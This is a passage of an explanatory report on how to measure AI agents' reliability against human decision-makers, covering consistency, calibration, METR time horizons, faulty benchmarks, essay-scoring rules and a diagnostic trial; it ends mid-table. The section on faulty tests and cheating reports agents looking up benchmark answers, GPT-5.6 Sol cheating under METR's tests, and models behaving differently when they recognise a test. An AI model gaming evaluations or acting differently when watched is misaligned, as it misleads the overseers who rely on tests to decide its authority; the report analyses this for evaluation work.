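To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and capped the result at 1. They had another model reword each instruction five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed date formats and the names of data fields. Most agents coped well with the failed tool calls and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that slightly misreads a question can run an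 entirely different search.

The safety measurement used a language model to read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds, which should worry a refund desk most, remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

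Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved clearly, but consistency did not, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

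This result comes partly from how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. On the dashboard, the agents' accuracy across both benchmarks runs from 16.7% to 80%, but their overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency and the most accurate scores 0.85. An agent that always fails gets full marks for consistency, and the robustness measure compares an agent only with itself. They designed the measures this way to separate reliability from capability, but as a result a much more useful agent can score only slightly higher on reliability.

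A consistency score alone can mislead a manager choosing between agents. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, one agent is right 20% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.72, while another is right 74.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of only 0.64. Since each agent ran every task five times, these figures imply that two runs of the same task both succeed about 11% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the second.

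The team's conclusion is better supported among strong agents, though. A third agent listed on the same page is right 71.5% of the time, has a consistency of 0.70, and succeeds on both of two runs about 62% of the time. The 74.7% agent is about three percentage points more accurate, but it succeeds on both runs only about one point more often.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with a single set of agent software, and other software might have given different results. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. Their method is more useful to an institution than their ranking, because the institution can run the same measurements on its own cases.

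They agree with the objection that better models will make all this unnecessary, but only for a system that is always right, since it would also always be consistent. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. That standard seems too strict for small refunds, because the clerks make errors too, but about right for decisions that nobody can reverse.

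### Subgroups and worst cases

An average can also hide a kind of case on which the system often fails. Suppose business customers make 5% of refund requests. If the system is right on 99% of other requests but only 60% of theirs, it is still right about 97% of the time.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, has a more extreme example. It sorts tasks into three tiers, labelled "A-go", "B-divert" and "C-stop", and counts a task as reliably solved only if the agent makes every decision correctly in all three attempts. On the B-divert tier, 11 of 13 agents solved no task reliably, and the best agent, GPT-5.6-luna, reliably solved 11% of the tasks. Other weaknesses varied by agent. GLM-5.3-Flash was less reliable on C-stop than on A-go, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse, so an institution couldn't assume that the cases that are hard for one system will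 be hard for another.

Excluding such cases from the operating conditions would require a rule that recognises them in advance, but the tier label a researcher assigned to the task may not be available in live work.

If a shop reports every subgroup, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose it splits 1,000 requests into 20 groups of 50, and the system's true error rate is 5% in all of them. There is a 54% chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 12% or more. Small groups can also look better than they are. Twenty requests without an error still leave an upper bound of about 14% on the true error rate. The shop should therefore choose the groups that matter before the test, include enough cases from each, and retest a suspicious group on new cases before drawing conclusions.

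*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the measures separate, as Rabanser and colleagues do with safety, and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. It also recommends reporting recurring failures, the severity of errors and how well the agent recovers from them.

For the worst cases, severity matters more than frequency. Rabanser and colleagues weight each task by its most severe violation, so that a task with many small slips doesn't outweigh one with a single severe error. A shop can also run each request several times and record the worst result as well as the average, to see which requests can produce a large wrongful payment.

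### Letting the system decide only when it is confident

Escalation is another way to contain errors that have no visible pattern. The system reports how confident it is in each answer, decides the confident cases and passes the rest to a person. Pan and colleagues argue that a system which detects a gap in its own reasoning and escalates has behaved reliably, and that testers should count this as a success. A shop still has to count how often the system escalates, because a system that escalates every case avoids errors without saving any work.

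A system's stated confidence can be tested for two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the confidence matches how often the system is right, so it gets about 80% of its 80%-confidence answers right. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by grouping tasks by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate, and averaging the gaps. Discrimination means that the system is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The measure is how often a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

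A refund system that is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding what to escalate. A system that is always overconfident but reports lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right is easier to work with, because the shop can ignore the stated percentages and set its own cutoff from test results.

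Suppose the refund system makes 30 errors in 1,000 requests, and its confidence scores separate right decisions from wrong ones fairly well. The shop ranks the requests by confidence and counts the errors above each possible cutoff. Clerks decide the requests below the cutoff, with their usual error rate of 5%.

| Coverage (share the system decides) | System's errors | System's error rate | Total errors, with clerks deciding the rest |
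|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.3% | 17 |
| 70% | 4 | 0.6% | 19 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% | 27 |

The system's error rate keeps falling as it decides fewer requests, but the combined number of errors by the system and the clerks is lowest at 90% coverage. Below that, the shop moves requests from a system that rarely gets them wrong to clerks who err more often. The clerks may also do worse than usual on the hard requests. If they got 15% of the 100 requests the system was least confident about wrong, the total at 90% coverage would be 27 errors instead of 17.

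Lower coverage also leaves less evidence. Four errors in 700 requests and two in 500 both give an upper bound of about 1.3%, so the test can't show that the stricter cutoff is safer. The shop would have to confirm the cutoff on new requests, as with the earlier split by refund size. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, every row would have an error rate of about 3%, and escalating more requests would add clerk costs and clerk errors without making the system's remaining decisions more accurate.

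Rabanser and colleagues found something close to this on τ-bench. Nearly all the agents were severely overconfident, and for most of them, dropping the least confident answers improved accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most agents could identify their likely failures at least to some extent. A company that runs customer service therefore shouldn't assume that an agent can detect when it needs help, even if it can in other work.

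The confidence figures came from asking each agent, after it had finished the task, to rate its answer from 0 to 100. In live use that would be too late, since the agent might already have sent the money. The shop would have to ask between the decision and the payment. It could also train a separate program on past cases to predict errors, but that requires many cases with known answers.

Disagreement between repeated runs is another possible signal. Suppose the shop runs each request five times and lets the system decide only when all five answers agree. Agent B would then decide about a third of requests, with an error rate of roughly 0.1%. Agent A would give the same answer on all five runs of every request, so it would decide every request and still be wrong 20% of the time. Comparing runs catches random errors but not systematic ones, so it can't replace checking answers against the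 correct ones.

### How reliable on how long a task

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, and puts it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work unattended.

METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

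$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. An 80% success rate is still low for someone deciding whether to delegate, but it is much closer to what they need than 50%.

In 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after a correction in March, put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Figures in METR's post on its modelling assumptions (2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

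| Model and curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 tasks | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 tasks, own slope | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 tasks, slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | about 5 |

The data don't show that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. In the first two rows, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. On their own, these figures suggest that capability has grown faster than dependability. But when METR fitted a single slope to all models instead of one for each, as in the third row, the gap returned to about what it had been for GPT-5. A shared slope forces the ratio between the two horizons to be equal for every model, so this doesn't prove that the gap stayed the same. However, the shared slope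 also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other curve METR tried.

The separate slopes are sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to give it a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only have improved its performance.

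An institution granting authority would probably want to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curves in the table gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds with its own slope and about two minutes with the shared slope. The gap between these figures shows how uncertain the estimate is, and neither should be taken as a measurement.

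The set of tasks matters at least as much as the curve. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January and re-estimated 14 models, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, with no change to the model. The current set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the confidence intervals often extend to half or double the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mostly because it did very well on a handful of them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

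All the tasks are well specified, and most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A clerk may need only ten minutes for a difficult refund, but a ten-minute horizon on software tasks is very weak evidence that a system can handle refunds. A shop would have to build its own set of refund requests, time its clerks on them and run the system on them repeatedly.

### Faulty tests and cheating

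All these measures assume that the test marks answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that developers had used to compare coding agents since 2024, often marked them wrongly. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop relying on the test. It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole set, so a model that wrote only correct fixes might score little more than 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests accounted for part of what looked like a limit of the models. Models had also seen some of the solutions during training, which raised their scores.

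OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It audited that set too in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The first audit looked at problems that models often failed, so it was bound to find mostly faults that made models look worse than they are. Tests that accept wrong answers would be among the problems that models seemed to solve, and these are more dangerous when the decision is whether to give a system authority, because they make it look better than it is. A shop that rechecks only the requests on which the system and the senior employees disagreed would make the same mistake, so it should also recheck some on which they agreed.

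Grading errors affect some measures more than others. If a test rejects a correct answer every time, the agent loses accuracy but still looks perfectly consistent. If the agent gave that answer with high confidence, it also looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 τ-bench tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, accuracy and predictability were higher on the sound tasks, but consistency did not change reliably.

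An agent can also reach the right answer without doing the task, so a high and very consistent score may only mean that it looked up the answers every time. The Princeton team found that agents on GAIA could open a file containing the answers, and that many went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The team blocked access to both before publishing its final results.

METR met a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when it detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports how much the result depended on that choice.

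| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. When deciding whether to give a system authority, it is sensible to count cheating as failure. A refund system that closes a case by exploiting a fault in the payment tool has failed, and may have done something much worse than refuse a valid claim. But even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's report before publication, which bears on how independent the evaluation was.

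A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it follows the rules more carefully in a test than at work, every measure in the test will be too favourable, and adding more test cases won't correct this. The Princeton team found that file paths on GAIA contained the benchmark's name, and removed it so that agents could not use it as a clue. A shop can similarly make its test harder to recognise by replaying real requests through the same tools and in the same format as live ones. It can also compare how often the system pays, refuses and escalates similar requests in the test and in live use. If those rates differ, the shop has reason to distrust the test, whatever the cause.

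## Comparing the system with human decision-makers

The shop also needs an error rate for its clerks, but it can greatly raise or lower that rate by choosing which clerks to test, which requests to give them and what help to allow.

### Which people and which cases

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but it would be easy to beat at deciding a shop's refunds, because most adults have never read the shop's refund policy. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, uses a much stronger comparison group. Its developers recruited 24 researchers with experience in the subjects of the tasks, paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and had at least two attempt each task. They used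 the best attempt as the human baseline.

If a system is compared with the best of several people's attempts, the standard it must meet rises with the number of people tested. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two people scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five scores 1.16 above it. Comparing with the best attempt makes sense for finding out whether a system can outdo experts. But when a shop sends each refund request to whichever clerk is free, its baseline should be the clerks' average score, weighted by how many requests each handles.

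The system and the people it is compared with should also be tested on the same cases. Suppose a shop tests its clerks on a set of requests that is half routine and half disputed, but tests the system on the shop's usual mix, in which only a fifth are disputed. If disputed requests are harder to decide, the system could score higher just because it was given fewer of them.

| | Right on routine requests | Right on disputed requests | Overall score in its own test |
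|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 98% | 83% | 90.5% |
| System | 97% | 80% | 93.6% |

The system does worse than the human decision-makers on both kinds of request, yet comes out three points ahead overall. Mistakes like this are common. Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations in 2025, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists the faults such reviews repeatedly find: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models tested on different items, and no statement of uncertainty.

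People in the comparison should have the time, information and tools they would have on the job. A clerk who normally telephones the warehouse should be able to do so in the test. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could question the same simulated business user as the AI could, and they could use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* did not allow such assistants for designing experiments or interpreting results. Either rule can be right, depending on whether people use AI in the job itself. If the shop's clerks already see the system's recommendation before they decide, they should see it in the test too, because the system would replace clerks who have that help.

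A comparison can also measure the system unfairly. *AppSci-Bench* compared each human attempt with the average of three *successful* builds by the AI, which overstates the AI's performance if other builds failed. Even so, the AI trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, calls a rigorous human comparison necessary but not sufficient, because a study may also have tested an outdated model or a weaker one from the same family, or failed to report its settings. The shop should count every run of the configuration it plans to use.

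### Blinding, numbers and uncertainty

The senior employees who judge the decisions shouldn't know which ones came from the system. Removing names may not be enough. 24 Канал's *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною* describes a study of university marking, led by Cambridge researchers, in which AI feedback was three to eight times longer than the lecturers' own, so its source would have been easy to guess. The shop can show its judges only the decision and the amount.

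People who see the system's answer before forming their own are also no longer an independent check on it. Spurthi Tallam, an engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers labelled subjective material with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's answers. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

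Testers often overlook how many people they need to test, as well as how many cases. Suppose two of a shop's clerks each decide 500 requests and get 92% and 96% right. Their average is 94%, but for estimating the accuracy of the shop's clerks in general, these are only two observations, and the usual 95% interval is 94% plus or minus 25 points. Giving the same two clerks more requests would not show how the other clerks perform. Testing twenty clerks whose scores varied by the same amount would narrow the interval to about 1.3 points either side.

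Giving the clerks and the system the same requests also makes the comparison more precise, because requests that both get wrong don't affect the difference between their error counts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the clerks get 50 wrong and the system gets 30 wrong, including 25 that both get wrong. The 95% interval for the system's advantage in error rate runs from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. If they had made the same numbers of errors on separate sets of 1,000 requests, it would run from 0.3 to 3.7. Both intervals ignore differences between clerks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

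A reader can't check any of this unless the tester reports it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

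### Agreement and correctness

Many comparisons don't use a reference standard and only measure how often the system agrees with people. Suppose the shop scores three systems against its clerks' decisions on 1,000 requests, and the clerks were wrong on 100 of them.

| System | Decisions that are correct | Agreement with the clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 90% |
| Copies the clerks, errors included | 900 | 100% |
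| Copies the clerks and adds 100 errors of its own | 800 | 90% |

The perfect system scores lower than the copy, and exactly the same as a system that is wrong twice as often as the clerks.

If the shop knows how often its reference is wrong, it can sometimes correct for this. For a yes-or-no decision, let *e* be the reference's error rate and *A* the measured agreement. If the system's errors have nothing to do with the reference's errors, the system's true accuracy is

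$$a = \frac{A - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With *e* at 10%, a measured agreement of 87.6% means the system is right 97% of the time. But the condition usually fails for a system trained on the clerks' past decisions, because it will have learned their mistakes too. The formula would then give the copying system an accuracy of 112.5%, from which the shop can at least tell that something is wrong, but it gives the system in the last row 100%, with no sign of a problem.

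Several people can agree closely and still all miss the same problem. Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. If the reviewers' rule covers only factual accuracy, they will all pass the answer, and a citizen who relies on it may miss the deadline.

### When the people disagree

The usual remedy is to have two readers judge each case and send disagreements to an expert. Suppose each reader is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of the other. They will disagree on 18% of cases and both be wrong on 1%. If the expert is wrong on 10% of the disputed cases, the final reference is wrong 2.8% of the time (1% plus 10% of 18%). But if the readers make the same mistakes because they learned the same faulty rule, they agree on those cases, so the expert never sees them and the reference is still wrong 10%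 of the time.

Leaving out disputed cases makes the test easier for both the system and the people it is compared with. In 2024, the company that evaluated Texas's essay-scoring engine received retraining data that consisted mainly of answers on which two human raters had agreed. Its report for the state, the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, acknowledges that this inflated the measured agreement between raters. On one sixth-grade essay question, the two raters gave the same mark for spelling and grammar 70.6% of the time in the part of that data held back for checking, compared with 66.9% in the full random sample.

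An expert's ruling also can't resolve every kind of disagreement, and a majority vote would turn them all into the same kind of label. If one clerk missed a date, the shop can correct the mistake. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the shop should amend the policy and recheck earlier answers. If the request lacks information anyone would need, the right answer is to ask the customer. Tallam adds that if reviewers split over whether to offer a refund at once or try to fix the product first, they disagree about policy, and the institution has to decide.

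Researchers often don't report how they handled disagreements among human reviewers. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on AI-written text. More than half did not say whether their reviewers agreed with each other, and fewer than a third explained how they had resolved disagreements.

### Acceptance rules for essay-scoring software

Automated essay scoring is unusual because it has numerical rules for accepting a system. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the most widely used rules to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer.

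The first rule requires a quadratic weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements heavily) of at least 0.70 between the engine and human raters. It equals

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two scores}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

where "by chance" means pairing the engine's score for one essay with a human score for another. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Suppose the engine's and the raters' scores have the same mean and a standard deviation of one point, so that the chance figure is 2. An engine that misses by one point on 40% of essays has an average squared difference of 0.4 and a kappa of 0.80. So does an engine that misses by two points on 10% of essays, although it gives the same score as the rater 90% of the time and the first engine does so only 60% of the time.

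Under the second rule, the engine's agreement with people must be less than 0.10 below people's agreement with each other. If two raters reach a kappa of 0.82, the engine needs more than 0.72. The third rule requires a standardised mean difference below 0.15. This is the gap between the engine's average score and the raters' average, divided by the standard deviation. On a six-point scale with a standard deviation of two points, the two averages must differ by less than 0.3 points.

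Besides these statistics, Williamson, Xi and Breyer's framework requires evidence that the engine suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, that it works across different tasks, and that it treats subgroups of students acceptably. They wrote their specific guidelines for engines that *complement* human scoring in high-stakes tests, so meeting those guidelines is weaker support for an engine that scores alone.

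### What the numbers miss

Kappa depends on how varied the students are. If the students in the example were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points instead of 1, the same engine making the same errors would have a kappa of about 0.59 and fail.

It also depends on how noisy the human scores are. Casabianca and colleagues distinguish one person's score for an essay from the "true score", the average that a very large number of raters would give. The engine's correlation with the true score is

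$$\text{corr}(M, T) = \frac{\text{corr}(M, H)}{\sqrt{\text{corr}(H_1, H_2)}}$$

where *M* is the engine's score, *H* is one rater's, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two raters' scores for the same essay. On one question they studied, two raters' scores correlated at 0.82, while the engine's correlation with the true score was 0.993. By the formula, the engine's correlation with a single rater was about 0.90. It agreed with each person better than people agreed with each other, because it had learned the average rater's habits without any one rater's random variation.

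Such a result does not prove that an engine is better than people, though a vendor may present it that way. The engine is certainly more predictable than a single rater, but it may have learned faults that the raters share. *Rater effects*, a journal editorial, reports that researchers generally consider consistent severity or leniency the most damaging fault in human raters. An engine that learns from uniformly severe raters will be just as severe and still pass all three rules.

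Casabianca and colleagues explore a measure of how well the engine predicts the true score, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error in predicting } T}{\text{variance of } T}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the engine does no better than giving every essay the average mark. One question had a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, which both easily met the older rules, but its PRMSE was only 0.25. Calculating PRMSE requires a sample of essays with several human ratings each, and the field has no accepted threshold for it. The measure also still treats the average rater as correct.

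A small difference in average scores can hide large errors that cancel out. Researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. The models tended to give weak essays higher marks than the human marker had, and strong essays lower marks, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. The Cambridge-led team found the same pattern with newer models on 761 psychology essays. It reported that the models matched the lecturers' grades only 35–65% of the time and were least accurate near grade boundaries, where errors matter most.

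Those figures are hard to interpret without a second lecturer's marks. If two lecturers' marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, essays that the first lecturer places 15 marks above average will, on average, be only 9 marks above average for the second. The second lecturer will also seem to pull marks towards the middle, because some of the first lecturer's highest marks were high partly by chance. To show that a model does this more than people do, a researcher has to compare it with another person marking the same essays. The Cambridge-led team's finding that the models rewarded length and elaborate vocabulary is more worrying, because it suggests a systematic error that students could exploit.

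### How Texas uses the rules

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, the state first had the engine rescore answers from spring 2023 that people had already marked, and checked the results for five groups of students. In spring 2024 the engine scored 9.7 million reading and writing answers and gave the only score for about 72% of them. People scored the rest, which included a random sample of roughly 10%, answers with unusual features, and answers on which the engine had low confidence. These scorers didn't see the engine's score, and their score was final.

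The company behind the engine, Cambium Assessment, also evaluated it. It used the kappa and mean-difference limits above and added a rule that on short answers the engine's rate of exact agreement could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. All the questions met the criteria on the full random sample. The averages for short answers were:

| Short answers | Two people, exact agreement | Engine and final human score, exact agreement | Two people, kappa | Engine and final human score, kappa |
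|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The second row is good evidence that escalation works here. People also found those answers harder to score, but the engine's agreement fell much further, so its confidence score picked out answers the engine should not score alone. The random sample also contains some of these answers, so it probably understates how well the engine does on the answers it does score alone.

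The first row is less impressive than it looks because the table compares the engine with a final score, which an expert settled wherever two raters disagreed, but compares each person with one other rater. The engine had also learned from the same raters' scores.

The engine's essay marks passed on kappa even though exact agreement with human marks was modest. On the fourth-grade essay, the engine's mark for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, matched the human mark 49% of the time and was at least two points away 11% of the time, yet its kappa was 0.87. The relative rule can be even easier to pass. Among low-confidence tenth-grade essays, two raters' marks for spelling and grammar had a kappa of only 0.32, so the engine's two component models passed that rule with kappas of 0.27 and 0.25, though they failed the rule on exact agreement.

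Texas applies its limits to the measured values, not to confidence bounds. This makes little difference with 30,000 answers, but Cambium checked the tenth-grade essay using 376 answers before the larger sample was ready. At that size, an agreement rate of 60% is uncertain by about five points either way, almost as much as the whole tolerance.

Texas used the same limits for each student group as for all students together. Nearly every question passed for every group, but one of the eight two-point questions failed for boys and one failed for students still learning English. A limit of 0.15 for each group would still allow the engine to overrate one group by nearly 0.15 and underrate another by as much, a gap of almost 0.30. The check also compares the engine with human raters within each group, so it can't detect a bias that the raters share.

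Complaints are also evidence, but they are a poor way to compare people with machines. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that schools asked for 64,489 reading tests to be rescored in spring 2026, and that the state raised more than 13,300 scores. People had given 42% of the original scores that changed, although they reviewed only about a quarter of all scores. This doesn't show that people are worse markers, because they receive the answers that are difficult for the engine to score, and schools choose which tests to send back. Success rates varied with that choice. In Dallas, 34% of 5,100 requests led to a higher score, while in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) another district reports that 3 of 60 tests moved up a performance level.

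Fewer than 0.5% of written answers reportedly had their scores changed, but this is not an error rate because nobody rescored most of the answers. People did all the rescoring, so a changed score shows a disagreement with a second human judgment, which might itself be wrong.

In England, by contrast, the exams regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, because its rules require human judgment. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson writes that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that marks are valid. She adds that a system may be meant to predict human marking, complement it, reproduce it with its flaws, or improve on it, and that each aim needs different evidence. A system meant to improve on human marking has to disagree with human markers sometimes, so other evidence is needed to show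 that it was right when it did.

### Decisions no person can grade

For refunds, two senior employees with the whole file can usually determine the right answer. In some work, such as research at the limits of a field, no available person can do so reliably.

Scientific peer review shows the difficulty of comparing an AI system with human decision-makers. In a pilot, the AAAI conference on AI gave authors and reviewers AI-written reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who responded to a survey agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These figures reflect opinions, not confirmed errors. But if the opinions are right, scoring the AI by its overlap with human reviewers would penalise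 it for its most useful findings.

Weak reviewers can also make a system seem to improve faster than it does. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, 20 of them have fatal flaws, and reviewers catch half of those, so the measured rate of flawed papers is 10%. A new version produces 15 flawed papers per 100, but its errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 3. The measured rate falls by 70%, from 10% to 3%, while the true rate falls by 25%, from 20% to 15%. The number of flawed papers that reviewers miss rises from 10 to 12.

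Instead of relying on a human grader, evaluators can wait for the outcome, such as whether other laboratories can repeat a result. This avoids depending on anyone's opinion, but it is slow, and the developer may have replaced the system by then. Luck also affects outcomes, so the test needs many decisions. If projects chosen by people succeed 25% of the time and those chosen by the system succeed 30% of the time, showing that the system is better with 95% confidence and 80% power requires almost 1,000 projects on each side. Past decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe, so nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out, which is known as the selective labels problem.

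Another approach is to use tasks whose answers the tester knows but the system doesn't. An editor could plant errors in sound papers and count how many the system finds, or give it a problem that someone has solved but not published. These tests produce clear scores quickly, but they only cover errors that people know how to make and problems that people can solve. A system that finds 95 of 100 planted errors may still miss most errors of the kind that no reviewer has ever noticed. The score also means little if the answers have leaked into the system's training data.

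The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose a person finds 20 confirmed errors in a set of papers, the AI finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The person found a third of the errors that the AI found. If she also found a third of all the errors, there were 60, and 20 remain undiscovered. But this assumes that the two search independently. If both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the true number is higher.

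A third substitute is to break the work into steps small enough for a person to check. A reviewer who can't judge a 200-step argument may be able to judge each step, but small error rates add up. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses, the whole argument has an 82% chance of being free of such errors. At 1% per step, that falls to 13%. Every step can also be correct while the argument as a whole answers the wrong question or relies on an assumption that appears in none of the steps. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended.

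## Controlled trials of AI decisions

Most of the comparisons between AI systems and people described so far used cases collected beforehand, so testers could leave out the awkward ones. A prospective trial takes real cases as they arrive, including blurred images and half-finished forms. The researchers also decide in advance what to measure and what counts as success, so they can't search the data afterwards for a favourable outcome.

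Randomisation makes the comparison between an AI system and people fair. If a shop assigns each new refund request to its clerks or its AI system by coin toss, the two groups of requests differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody recorded. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from how the shop handled them. The trial also lets the shop compare whole processes, including queues, escalations and repeat complaints, which it can't see by testing the AI system on old requests.

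### A diagnosis without a specialist

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system it had allowed in any field of medicine. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care office take the photographs, and the system reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist, and those with a negative result are usually advised to have another check in a year. The specialist will discover a false positive, but nobody reviews a negative result, so a false negative can go unnoticed for a year.

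The FDA relied partly on the trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care offices. The staff who ran the system had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. IDx, which developed the system, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

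The reference standard used better images than the system had. Certified photographers took stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the system's output.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Level the trial had to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
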